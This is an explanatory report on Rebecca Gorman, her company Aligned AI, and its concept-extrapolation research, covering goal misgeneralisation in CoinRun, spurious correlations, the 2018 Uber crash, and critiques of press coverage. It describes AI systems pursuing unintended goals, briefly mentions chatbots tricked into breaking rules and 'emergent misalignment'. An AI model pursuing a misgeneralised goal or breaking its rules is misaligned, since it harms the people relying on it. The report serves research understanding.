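# Rebecca Gorman's interviews, talks and press coverage on Aligned AI

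## Rebecca Gorman, Aligned AI and the company's launch

Rebecca Gorman is the co-founder and chief executive of Aligned AI, a small company in Oxford, England, that works on getting artificial intelligence to do what people want. She launched it in February 2022 with Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who had spent ten years at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied the largest threats to humanity. Most of her interviews date from 2023. In them she argues that AI systems pick up the wrong concepts from their training data, and that they will become safer and more useful once they learn concepts closer to human ones.

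### Business, philosophy and a talk in San Francisco

Gorman grew up in Silicon Valley and learned to program at eight. In EnSpire Oxford's written interview *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*, she recalls learning from technologists at Xerox PARC, a computing laboratory, starting small businesses throughout her childhood, and dreaming at 14 of reading about her own triumphs in Forbes. She went on to study business. In *AI Safety*, a September 2023 episode of the podcast The Dejargonizer, she explained that friends who programmed had told her computer science was for people who didn't write code at home. She found that people in business were building AI because companies wanted to predict what would make them money. She made her first AI system there at about 18, a little over 20 years before the podcast interview.

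That "first AI" appears in nearly every biography of her. She gave the podcast's host, Amir Mizroch, no details about it, but from the context it was probably a model for business predictions. She has a philosophy degree, but she told Mizroch that her interest in AI began with data science and the limits that follow from how the systems work.

Gorman was living in San Francisco when she heard Armstrong give a talk. She told Lev-Ram (2023), in the Fortune profile *Meet Rebecca Gorman, whose company, Aligned AI, is trying to match up*, that the talk was about how an AI will get people's wishes wrong if it has only their behaviour to go on. Someone who checks their phone 200 times a day may enjoy it or may wish they could stop, and the log of taps looks the same either way. The two began doing research together. In EnSpire Oxford's *Dr Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of Aligned AI*, Armstrong says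 that Gorman was already preparing to launch a company when they teamed up, and that he had decided his own ideas were ready to move beyond theory.

### The terms, with one example

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend and to respect what they value. The other terms Gorman and her interviewers use describe ways a system can fail to do this, and a made-up delivery robot can illustrate all of them.

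Suppose a firm trains the robot on a few streets where the customer always happens to live in the last house. The robot earns a reward, a numerical signal that marks success, whenever a parcel reaches the customer, so driving to the last house earns the reward every time. The link between "last house" and "customer" is a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but is not what the firm meant the robot to learn.

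Now the firm sends the robot to a street where the customer lives halfway along. This difference between the training data and what the robot encounters in use is a distribution shift. Some shift is unavoidable because no training set covers every situation.

The robot steers around prams and stops for cars, but delivers the parcel to the wrong house. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the intended one. This failure is harder to notice than a robot falling over, since the robot still appears to work. Nothing in its training could have exposed the mistake, because both goals earned the same reward there.

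Press coverage of Aligned AI uses these words more loosely. In a September article about the company for Fortune, Kahn (2023) treats "misgeneralizations" as the jargon for spurious correlations. The company's press release, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, extends "misgeneralization" to chatbots that users trick into breaking their rules. That may be fair, but a chatbot that breaks its rules after a clever prompt has not obviously learned a wrong goal in the way the robot has.

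### The launch in February 2022

Armstrong announced the company on 17 February 2022 in a post titled *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. The EA Forum's *Aligned AI* entry describes the firm as a benefit corporation (a for-profit company that also commits itself to some public good) that aims to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic harm to humanity's future. One reader of the launch post asked whether it was a UK or US benefit corporation, who the other founders were, and how much funding it had. The reply was that the company was "UK based currently" and that Gorman was the other co-founder, but it included no funding figures.

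The company bet on "value extrapolation", which it later developed under the name concept extrapolation. Armstrong illustrated it with an AI that learns about human happiness from videos of happy people. The AI might conclude that it should make people happy, or that it should produce more such videos, and the videos fit the second reading better. Armstrong wanted an AI that would consider both readings and pursue both. He said that solving this problem was necessary and almost sufficient for alignment. The company planned to sell "alignment as a service" for limited, present-day AI first, so that its methods would spread widely before anyone built a machine with general human-level intelligence.

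The comments were mostly friendly, but several readers wanted to know what had changed to make Armstrong think a machine could carry human values correctly into unfamiliar situations. Researchers had argued about this for years. One reader who knew his earlier work had voted the post down because it lacked this explanation. This reader would have backed a company with some good ideas to try out, and objected only to the suggestion that a long-disputed idea had now become a way to build aligned AI "for real this time".

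The company answered that the problem seemed central to alignment, so progress on it would matter whatever happened elsewhere, and that the team had already come up with some key concepts, which suggested the problem was ready to be worked on. Both are reasons for optimism, but neither describes a new technique, which is what the sceptic had asked for.

Another reader thought the idea was a decade old. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and had more self-control, and then act on that. Armstrong replied that Yudkowsky's scheme extrapolates the person and derives the values from the result. His own extrapolates features and concepts from one model of the world to another, and can begin without any knowledge of human psychology. This difference explains how the company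 could later test its method on a video game that has no human values in it.

The exchange about how anyone would recognise success went less well for the company. It compared the problem to the Moon landing as NASA saw it in 1968, when engineers had solved many related problems and had good reason to trust the rest of the plan. It said confidence in value extrapolation would come from success wherever full testing was possible (an AI that runs a school from a list of moral principles, for instance), from theory about extreme cases, from failed attempts to break the method, and from looking inside the system. The reader answered that everyone in the field was already aiming for most of this. The company replied, "Yes, the list isn't very novel", and pleaded urgency.

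Some commenters discussed the business. One guessed that the method involved training several models on the same data and watching for disagreement between them. This reader liked the idea but worried that paying customers would distract the company from the dangers of more advanced AI. Another advised selling alignment in a package with help on bias and privacy, which companies already wanted to buy. A third asked whether Aligned AI could align a language model with 20 billion parameters, and at roughly what price. Armstrong told this reader to contact Gorman on LinkedIn.

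### Four days of questions

From 1 to 4 March 2022, the company took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, Armstrong expected to give most of the answers, with some from Gorman and a colleague, Oliver Daniels-Koch. He opened by restating the aim of reducing existential risk, and added that someone had to distribute alignment methods as well as create them.

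A commenter who claimed no expertise asked about an AI that learns people's preferences from rooms with a chess board in them and then goes outside. It would meet things its trainers had not thought to include, and form concepts the trainers could neither review nor understand. The company replied that an AI which knows how fragile human values are will behave much more cautiously. The commenter then asked whether a cautious AI should act on the values it knew and risk harming others, or wait, and how long it should wait if some value might always be missing. Nobody answered in the thread. Gorman partly answered 18 months later on The Dejargonizer, saying that such a system needs some information in advance about human priorities, such as an instruction to treat a possible pedestrian as a pedestrian.

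Gorman's part of the session was about business. Asked why Aligned AI was a company and not a charity, she recalled asking Armstrong how alignment research would get into real products. He would say that DeepMind, OpenAI and the other leading laboratories would build it in. She would ask, "But what about everybody else?", and the company was their answer. She also hoped to attract talented people who would otherwise take well-paid jobs elsewhere to give the money away.

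The same questioner asked whether anyone would buy alignment unless governments required it. Gorman compared her planned product to computer-aided design software, which engineers use, though no law requires it, because they want their bridges to stay up. Companies similarly want to avoid the legal settlements and public-relations costs that follow when an AI goes wrong. The comparison works where the buyer pays for the failure, but less well where the harm falls on strangers or is a catastrophe too large for any settlement to cover. The company had said it was founded to reduce the risk of such a catastrophe.

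### The pitch in 2023

By the time of the Fortune profile of 10 August 2023, the emphasis had moved to the company's product and business. Lev-Ram wrote that Gorman and her team were building "an alternative to OpenAI", a model that learns "concepts that correspond to ours". Gorman believed that better guardrails would cut the time and cost of putting AI models to work and reduce biased or false output. She also said that the company had "more inbound sales inquiries than we can service". The profile mentions existential risk once, as the subject Armstrong was working on when he and Gorman met.

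The phrase "alternative to OpenAI" is Lev-Ram's, and it promises too much if it suggests a rival to ChatGPT. The next month Fortune put the company's recent funding round at $730,000. Aligned AI did compete with OpenAI on one narrower product, a filter for harmful chatbot replies. Kahn (2023), in *Some small startups making headway on generative A.I.’s biggest challenges*, a newsletter from May, gives these results:

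| Test | Aligned AI's filter | OpenAI's filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Challenge created by Jigsaw, a Google division | 97% | 32% |
| Evaluation data supplied by OpenAI | 93% | 79% |

The gap is much smaller on OpenAI's own data, so the choice of test matters. Gorman was cautious about the better score. She told Kahn that a business chatbot may hold hundreds of thousands of conversations, and that missing 3% of the toxic ones would still do a lot of damage.

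The 2023 pitch is consistent with the one from 2022. Aligned AI had always planned to sell to ordinary companies first, and Gorman told Kahn she expected the methods that make chatbots less toxic to help keep future systems from harming people in other ways. Still, a reader who knew Aligned AI only from the August profile would have thought it was an ethically minded business-software company, and would not have guessed that its founders had set out to prevent human extinction.

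Fortune also described the company as "two years in" on 10 August and "one-year-old" on 28 September. It had launched in February 2022, so it was about 18 months old on the first date and 19 months old on the second, and the writers may have rounded in different directions. Lev-Ram may also have counted some of the work before the launch.

### Her appearances, and what survives of them

Much of the remaining record consists of announcements that Gorman would speak or had spoken. The London Futurists podcast episode *Aligning AI, before it's too late* comes with a summary and a list of links, including one to a recording of her at the Cambridge Union, the university's debating society. The AI Accelerator Institute, which runs industry events, has published her biography but no text of a talk.

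| Date | Appearance | What survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2022 | Question-and-answer session, Effective Altruism Forum | Full text |
| July 2023 | Brainstorm Tech, Fortune's conference in Utah, as one of a group of chosen founders | A mention in Lev-Ram's profile; no talk text |
| 20 September 2023 | The Dejargonizer, 21 minutes | Audio and full transcript |
| Undated | Cambridge Union, on whether AI is an existential threat | Video recording |
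| Undated, after the September 2023 CoinRun result | London Futurists | Audio and show notes; no transcript |
| Undated, 2023 or later | EnSpire Oxford | Full written interview |
| Undated, 2023 or later | AI Accelerator Institute event pages | Biography only; no talk text |
| October and November 2025 | Demystifying Technology, her own podcast | Audio, episode notes and chapter lists; no transcript |

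*The Dejargonizer* is therefore the best single source for how she explains her work when someone presses her for plain words.

Little has appeared since 2023. In 2025 Armstrong and Gorman published a forum post on "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. That August Aligned AI (2025) announced "AI Chaperones", a method to detect and prevent one-sided emotional attachments to chatbots. Gorman's podcast, Demystifying Technology (2025), followed in the autumn. It has three episodes, on sexualised chatbots, on the mystique that she thinks technology companies build around their models, and on what its notes call "the myth of AI driven job cuts". Judging by the notes, she mainly criticises the companies' conduct, whereas in 2023 she mainly criticised how their systems learn. Web and news searches turn up no interview,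 talk or company announcement of hers from 2026.

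## How Gorman explains AI failure and concept extrapolation

Mizroch banned jargon from The Dejargonizer, so Gorman made her argument there with examples. The simplest is a car that treats everything red as a stop sign.

### Red jackets and stop signs

Suppose engineers train the car's software on pictures of roads where stop signs happen to be the only red things. As with the delivery robot and the last house, the wrong rule then does as well as the right one, so software that has learned "stop at red" scores 100%. Testing it on pictures held back from training doesn't reveal the mistake, because they come from the same roads. The engineers see a perfect score and release the car, which works correctly until it meets something red that isn't a stop sign.

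Then Gorman walks down the street in her red jacket and the car stops. She pointed out that this could be dangerous if there are cars behind it.

Software might learn "red" instead of "stop sign" because red is easier to learn. In *Concept Extrapolation*, a short primer on the company's method, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) attribute this to inductive bias, a learning system's tendency to favour some solutions, often the simplest, when several fit the data. A classifier trained on images of wolves on snow and foxes on grass may learn to tell white from green instead of wolves from foxes.

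Mizroch asked whose values Aligned AI meant to put into AI, given how much people fight over values. Gorman replied that the company neither needs nor intends to define a set of human values. The problem, she said, is that today's AI "can't follow any set of human values" because it can't follow human concepts. Telling a system not to hurt people achieves little if the system identifies people by something that usually, but not always, appears with them.

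It makes sense to work on concepts before values, since every set of values needs the concept of a person. But the company can't avoid values for long. A system that must act before anyone has answered its questions needs a ranking of which mistakes are worse. Gorman's rule of treating a possible pedestrian as a pedestrian puts the pedestrian's safety above the passenger's time. Few people would object to that value judgement, but someone at the company or its customer has to make it.

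### The remedy, applied to a collapsed lung

Concept extrapolation, as Franklin and colleagues define it, means taking a concept, feature or goal from a narrow training context and extending it safely to a more general one. They use death as an example. Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because permanent unresponsiveness and brain decay always accompanied it. Then surgeons learned to stop and restart a heart, so a police AI with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. The primer's term for this kind of breakdown is "model splintering", and the solution is to extend the concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. For death, people did this by changing the definition to brain death.

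Gorman's main medical example is an AI trained to find collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the training images showed patients whom doctors had already given a chest drain, which appears on an X-ray as a white blob with a line coming off it. The blob is much easier to recognise than the collapsed lung, so the AI learned to find drains. This shortcut is terrible because the patients who most need a diagnosis don't have a drain yet.

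With her technology, the case would go roughly like this:

1. The system notices something new: X-rays in which the blob and the other signs of a collapsed lung no longer appear together.
2. It acts cautiously, perhaps by sending those X-rays to a radiologist instead of reporting a healthy lung.
3. It forms candidate meanings. "Collapsed lung" could mean the blob with the line, or it could mean the look of the lung itself.
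4. It asks a practitioner whether the blob is what they mean by a collapsed lung. The practitioner says no, and the system drops that meaning.

Gorman gave Mizroch only the question and the answer for this case. The rest applies her general description to it, and the radiologist is a guess at what she would consider cautious.

She also explained why good candidate explanations matter. A small child who gets hit for taking a sibling's sweet will learn the lesson in two or three tries if they suspect that taking the sweet was the reason, but may need hundreds if they wonder whether it was the time of day or a shadow on the wall. She thinks today's AI learns in the second way.

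The account leaves out a good deal, starting with how the system detects a change that matters. Two sets of X-rays differ in countless ways, and most of the differences, such as the make of the scanner, have nothing to do with lungs. The primer relates the problem to distribution shift but gives no test for it. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough*, adds some detail about ACE, the company's algorithm. ACE looks for differences between the training data and the new data, forms an old and a new hypothesis about its objective, and checks which better explains the new data. It repeats this until one fits. This explains where the hypotheses come from better than it explains how ACE选 selects the differences worth forming hypotheses about.

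Beyond her rule about possible pedestrians, Gorman is also vague about how an AI should choose a cautious action. Mizroch suggested that a cautious car would stop, assume it was about to hurt someone, and shut down. Stopping is what the car did when it saw her red jacket, but Gorman answered only that concept extrapolation helps AI do more of what it should and less of what it shouldn't.

An algorithm that could ask people understandable questions may have been further off than Gorman made it sound. Eight days after the podcast, Kahn reported that it might be possible "in the future" to combine something like ACE with a language model, so that the algorithm could express its objective in ordinary language. Perhaps the company had a way to ask with pictures, but Gorman didn't describe one.

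The primer is clearer about what happens after the system gets an answer. Franklin and colleagues say it is essential to keep retraining the system on new data while it is in use, which they call continual learning. Their example of death raises another difficulty, though. The concept of brain death came from people deciding what should count as death, not from closer study of old cases. A practitioner whom the system asks about a new kind of situation may likewise have no settled answer to give.

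### Rulers and chest drains

Gorman's second medical example was a skin-cancer detector that had learned to look for rulers, because photographs of tumours often include one, unlike most photographs of harmless moles. She didn't name a study for it, and the primer doesn't use it, so it works better as an illustration than as evidence.

The chest-drain case has a firmer basis. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Oakden-Rayner and others on hidden stratification, in which a model's good average score hides its poor performance on a group of patients. In the primer, people thought the classifier worked until it turned out to be detecting drains. In the podcast, Gorman also says that it worked well in the lab, failed in the field and went back to the lab for diagnosis. Those details appear only there, and she may have added them to make a better story.

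Benjamin Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, cites a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues. Networks trained to detect pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays did worse on images from other hospitals than on unseen images from the first.

### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Gorman told Mizroch about an autonomous vehicle, which she didn't name, that hit someone crossing where there was no crosswalk. She said the car couldn't recognise a human there because such crossings were underrepresented in the training data. Kahn names Uber and goes further, saying that the training data showed pedestrians only in crosswalks and that the software had learned to identify crosswalks instead of people.

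The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had the car's own records. Its final report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs how the software labelled the woman:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
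| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the changes of label caused the failure. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history and predicted its path from the new label. It would predict, for example, that a bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. The software therefore kept losing the evidence that something was moving steadily across the road.

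Gorman was right that the missing crosswalk mattered. The NTSB found that the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. The investigators attributed this to the system's design, not to a shortage of jaywalkers in the training data, though such a shortage may have contributed to the shifting labels. Kahn's version, that the software had simply learned to detect crosswalks, is harder to defend because the software could predict a mid-block crossing for anyone it consistently labelled a pedestrian.

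Both versions also leave out most of what the investigators blamed. The probable cause was the operator, who looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Uber's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second because the company worried about false alarms.

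The investigators' account supports Gorman's remedy better than her own does. The software had a label for things it could not identify and applied it 5.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then treated the unknown object as stationary and ignored it unless it lay directly in the car's path. Gorman's pedestrian rule is meant to prevent this kind of mistake. But nobody could have answered a question in five seconds, and the braking delay shows why engineers hesitate to make a car cautious, since braking hard for every doubtful object is also dangerous.

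### Can a system tell that something is new?

Gorman's whole remedy depends on the AI noticing when a situation differs from its training. Plaut's group has tested this with CoinRun, the video game Aligned AI used for its own demonstration. The agent trains on levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end. The researchers then move the coin, and the agent usually runs past it to the wall.

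In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let the agent ask an expert for a move at any step. The expert was a second agent trained on levels with moved coins. They compared ways of deciding when to ask over 1,000 levels. Five used the agent's uncertainty about its next move, and two used Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns what normal inputs look like and scores new ones by how far they differ. One of these two applied it to the picture on the screen, and the other to the agent's internal representation of that picture.

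The five uncertainty measures and the anomaly detector all beat never asking for help. But asking at random, with a fixed chance at every step, clearly beat the uncertainty measures and roughly tied with the anomaly detector. The agents using the uncertainty measures mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after they had passed the coin.

Trinh and colleagues traced the problem to the agent's internal representation, which they concluded did not contain the coin at all. They trained two helpers directly on the moved-coin levels to decide when to call the expert. The helper given the screen image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper given only the agent's internal representation called 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. An agent with no trace of the coin in its internal state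 can't check whether its trainers meant the coin to be the goal, which is a serious problem for a system that is supposed to monitor itself.

Plaut reports a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and others in which the expert keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent has called. Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent calls when the probability of its most likely move drops below a threshold. In the other, it calls with a fixed probability at every step. More sophisticated detectors, including Deep-SVDD, failed to beat a random decision at the start of each level about whether to call. The differences were modest, with average scores ranging from about 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10, and Plaut describes even the best methods as only moderately successful.

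The fixed chance is the random baseline from 2024, renamed, and it works as a rough timer. With a 1% chance per step, an agent has a 10% chance of calling for help within 10 steps and a 63% chance within 100. An agent that grabs the coin early will probably finish without help, while one stuck at the wall will eventually call. But Plaut points out that running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If pursuing the wrong goal killed the agent, the call would often come too late.

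These experiments show that standard novelty detectors struggle to detect the kind of change Gorman cares about, a small familiar object in an unfamiliar place. None of them tested ACE, which received examples of the new levels before selecting a goal.

Work on robots suggests the same division. *Sentinel*, the failure detector in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), handles erratic movement separately from steady behaviour that makes no progress, because the second takes longer to detect. An agent waiting at the wrong wall is an example of the second. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines uncertainty about actions with a check for observations that look unfamiliar in the robot's own representation. This filters out irrelevant novelty, but it could miss anything the robot never learned to represent, as happened with the coin.

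### Do current models still fail in strange ways?

Gorman said in 2023 that even when an AI does an acceptable job, it lacks "the kinds of concepts that we do", and "so it fails in weird ways". Later work supports part of this. Plaut cites 2025 research in which language models of all sizes did worse under distribution shift in a wide range of settings. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) studies AI agents serving simulated airline and shop customers, and focuses on "silent" failures, which can look like success because the agent misses its goal without any error or crash. Neither result proves that the models' concepts are unlike ours, since people also do worse in unfamiliar surroundings and fail without noticing.

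Her stronger claim, that AI can't follow any set of human values, no longer fits the evidence. In a 2025 experiment that Plaut describes, Bonagiri and others gave 12 language models 144 tasks involving software tools. They added a short plain-English instruction to quit if the model could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Average safety, which another language model scored from 0 to 3, rose by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The Gemini, Claude and GPT models gained 0.64 on safety. The instruction didn't define negative consequences, so the models must already have had a usable idea of harm. Plaut warns that the reminder about safety, rather than the option to quit, may have caused the improvement. This makes little difference to Gorman's claim, because the models acted on a human concept in either case.

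Language models also give some indication of when they may be wrong. Plaut and his colleagues tested 15 of them on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The chat models' probabilities did not match how often they were right, but answers with higher probabilities were more likely to be correct, and this link was stronger in more capable models. That is a more promising start for self-monitoring than the CoinRun agent, though answering multiple-choice questions is very different from driving on a busy road.

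### faAIr, EquitAI and the prompt evaluator

The London Futurists notes list two tools alongside ACE, both for gender bias. faAIr measures the bias in language models. For example, a model might read that a doctor shouted at a nurse because "she" was late, and take "she" to be the nurse. The tool is meant to change the gender in a sentence and compare what the model does with each version, while allowing for legitimate differences, such as suggesting different names for girls and boys. EquitAI is meant to reduce the bias in generative AI.

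The problem they address persists. GenderBench, a separate set of tests, finds that language models associate occupations with gender stereotypes, although decisions such as hiring seem much less affected. The problem also doesn't fit Gorman's theory well. A model that treats nurses as women by default has used gender as a proxy for a job, much as the car used red as a proxy for a stop sign. But many people make the same assumption, and the model learned it from their writing, so giving AI more human concepts would not obviously help.

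The 2022 prompt evaluator was meant to catch attempts to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous answers. It used one language model to check whether each request was safe to pass to another. This works only if the first model can already recognize reasonably well what people consider dangerous.

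## The 2023 CoinRun announcement and what the paper shows

On 28 September 2023, eight days after Gorman's appearance on The Dejargonizer, Aligned AI announced that concept extrapolation had worked in a video game. Its press release claimed that the company was "the first to surpass a key benchmark called CoinRun" and said that its algorithm, ACE, worked out that it should go for the coin "just as a human would". Gorman called the result "a seismic shift for countless industries" and looked forward to cars that could drive from San Francisco to Phoenix on streets they had never seen.

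She gave Kahn at Fortune more specific examples. She said a robot that has learned to pick up a cup in a simulator should be able to pick up different cups, in different rooms and lighting, without retraining. It should also be safe to work beside, whereas many industrial robots have to stay in cages. She thought ACE could help with content moderation too, where the company already had results on toxic language.

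Kahn also reported that the company raised its $730,000 in an angel round, an early investment from private backers, at a valuation of $24 million. If the valuation includes the new money, the investors bought about 3% of the company. Gorman said a patent on ACE was pending.

### A coin that moves

OpenAI built CoinRun to test whether an agent trained on some levels could play new ones. In the original design, described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the agent starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right, with deadly obstacles in between. The agent earns a reward only for collecting the coin, and a level ends when it does so, dies or reaches 1,000 time steps.

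Because the coin never moves during training, an agent earns the same reward whether it aims for the coin or just goes right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to show that agents trained this way still dodge the obstacles but usually run past a coin placed at random.

The researchers also replaced the wall at the end with one the agent could pass through. The agent reached that wall 114 times and kept going right every time. So it had learned to move right rather than to go to the wall, although its training had not distinguished between those two goals either.

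The paper behind the company's announcement, which Gorman co-wrote, puts this in terms of two reward functions. For Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, R is the true reward, which is 1 when the agent first gets the coin and 0 otherwise. R′ is 1 when the agent first reaches the right-hand end. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if there is some R′ for which both of these hold:

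- In the training levels, the agent behaves roughly as a maximiser of R would, and also roughly as a maximiser of R′ would.
- In the test levels, it still behaves roughly as a maximiser of R′ would, but a maximiser of R would behave differently.

### Fifty levels and one question

Gorman had told Mizroch that a system should ask people what they mean, without explaining how an algorithm would put the question. The CoinRun paper has an answer, which is to use pictures. The procedure goes like this:

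1. The agent trains on ordinary levels and learns which situations bring a reward. Its data for each situation are the last two screen images, which together show movement, and a grey bar that encodes its action.
2. It explores 50 levels with moved coins, heading mainly right, and saves the images from the first 50 time steps. It receives no reward.
3. ACE compares these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produces two candidate reward functions. In the experiment, one corresponded to going right and the other to getting the coin.
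4. A person looks at two images, one for each candidate, and picks the one that shows success.
5. The agent trains for another 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function as its reward. The game itself still gives it none.

Step 2 produces at most 2,500 time steps of new experience, compared with 200 million in the standard agent's original training. The person answers only one either-or question, which provides a single bit of information.

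One bit is enough because ACE has already reduced the possible goals to two. Choosing among eight would take three yes-or-no questions, and choosing among a thousand about ten, so a much harder problem would still need few questions. The difficult part is getting the right goal onto the list. Even this small game has at least a third candidate, the wall.

The company also tried a "prudent" agent, which skips the question and maximises the average of the two candidate rewards, so it tries both to go right and to get the coin. If taking the coin ends the level, as it does in the original game, the agent would have to visit the right-hand end first and then come back, which gives it more chances to die.

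Armstrong and colleagues do not disclose how ACE performs step 3, calling the algorithm proprietary. They say only that it uses unlabelled data and "diversification", which means training several models that all fit the data and then identifying the right one. This is a serious gap because step 3 is the invention. Readers can check the definition and the scoring, but they can't rebuild the agent from the paper.

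The detectors that Trinh and colleagues tested mostly missed the coin, so it would be particularly useful to know how ACE found it. One of those detectors worked from screen images, as ACE did, but it did only slightly better than the agent's own uncertainty, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. ACE may have succeeded because it had 50 levels of the new kind.

### The four scores

The company tested its agents on 50,000 further levels with the coin in random places.

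| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline that always heads right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE, no human choice | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE with the human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The baseline chooses at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. It still gets the coin in more than half the levels because the coin is often in its path.

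Armstrong and colleagues describe ACE's result as a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent. They divide 16.20 by 3.63 to get about 4.5. In raw counts, the ACE agent got the coin in 35,850 levels, 21% more than the standard agent's 29,565.

Subtracting the baseline avoids counting accidental coin hits as skill. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the original experiment and then made the coin invisible. Their standard agent earned almost the same reward as before, so it must have been hitting the coin by accident. But because the ratio's denominator is only 3.63, small changes in the baseline affect the result a lot. If the baseline had been two points higher, the same two agents' scores would have given a nearly nine-fold improvement.

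The prudent agent's score may be the best evidence for ACE. The agent scored 9.92 points above the baseline before anyone answered a question, and the human choice added only 6.28 more. So the candidate rewards must have contained some real information about the coin.

Even the best agent missed the coin in 28.3% of levels. Some of those misses may have been deaths or timeouts on the way to the coin, which would be failures of skill rather than of goal, but the paper does not break the misses down by cause. It also has no comparison with an agent that received the true reward on levels with moved coins, which would have shown how many of these misses an agent of this kind could avoid.

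Armstrong and colleagues give examples of the agents' behaviour. In one level, both agents pass the coin, then the standard agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the ACE agent turns back. In another, the standard agent stays on the left, away from monsters, while the ACE agent jumps straight to the coin before the monsters reach it. These cases are hand-picked, but they would be hard to explain if ACE had only made the agent better at going right.

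### What Fortune reported

Kahn cautioned that the achievement still had to hold up in real-world testing, but his account of the experiment differs from the paper in several places.

| Point | Kahn | Armstrong and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What ACE stands for | Algorithm for concept extraction | Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation |
| Who selects the goal | ACE tests which hypothesis better fits the new data | A person chooses between two images |
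| The 59% score | The previous best AI software | A standard agent the company trained itself |
| The baseline | Random actions | Random choice among three rightward moves |

The selection of the goal matters most. The new levels contained no rewards, so they gave no evidence that the right goal was the coin rather than the wall. An algorithm could choose between the two on its own only with a further assumption, such as a preference for objects over directions.

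Kahn may have been describing a method the company hadn't published. When Armstrong announced the result to other researchers online, he wrote that the company had ways to choose the best reward without human feedback, and that he would explain them another time. The paper is more cautious, saying in a footnote that the agent will "ultimately" be able to choose for itself and leaving the matter to later papers.

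The 59% was not a record either. Armstrong and colleagues note that their scores differ considerably from those in the 2022 study because the two teams used different baselines, though one of that study's authors had told them their scoring method was reasonable. "First to surpass" is also a strange claim, because Langosco and colleagues designed the test to demonstrate a failure and it had no pass mark.

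The press release doesn't mention the human choice. The company can fairly answer that the game gave the agent no reward on the new levels, and that one bit is very little help. Still, a person told the agent which goal was correct, and the 71.70% depends on it. The process also differs somewhat from what a human would do, since someone who has played a platform game before would probably go for the coin in the first level, without 50 levels of exploration. Armstrong told Kahn that he saw good progress with half that number, and that the company was aiming for "zero shot" learning, in which the system gets the goal right the first time.

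### Moving the coin during training

This particular fault has a simpler fix. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent could then handle coins placed anywhere.

ACE still has a purpose because, unlike the varied levels, its new levels come without rewards. Designers also have to know in advance what to vary, which is easy once someone has identified the coin as the problem. But Shah and colleagues stress how hard it is to anticipate every relevant kind of variety, even for image classifiers. They also suggest keeping all the goals that fit the training data and deferring to people where those goals disagree, an approach close to ACE. They warn that such a system may be too cautious if it acts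 only when all the goals agree.

But ACE needs data from the new situation before it can help. In CoinRun, an agent can explore 50 levels with the wrong goal without hurting anyone. A self-driving car can't safely learn about jaywalkers that way, though recordings from human drivers might provide the data instead.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) automate the search for revealing levels. In their example, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in one corner. If it is there in 99 mazes out of 100, a mouse that always runs to the corner gets at least 99% of the possible reward, and training that stops within 1% of the best score may never correct this behavior.

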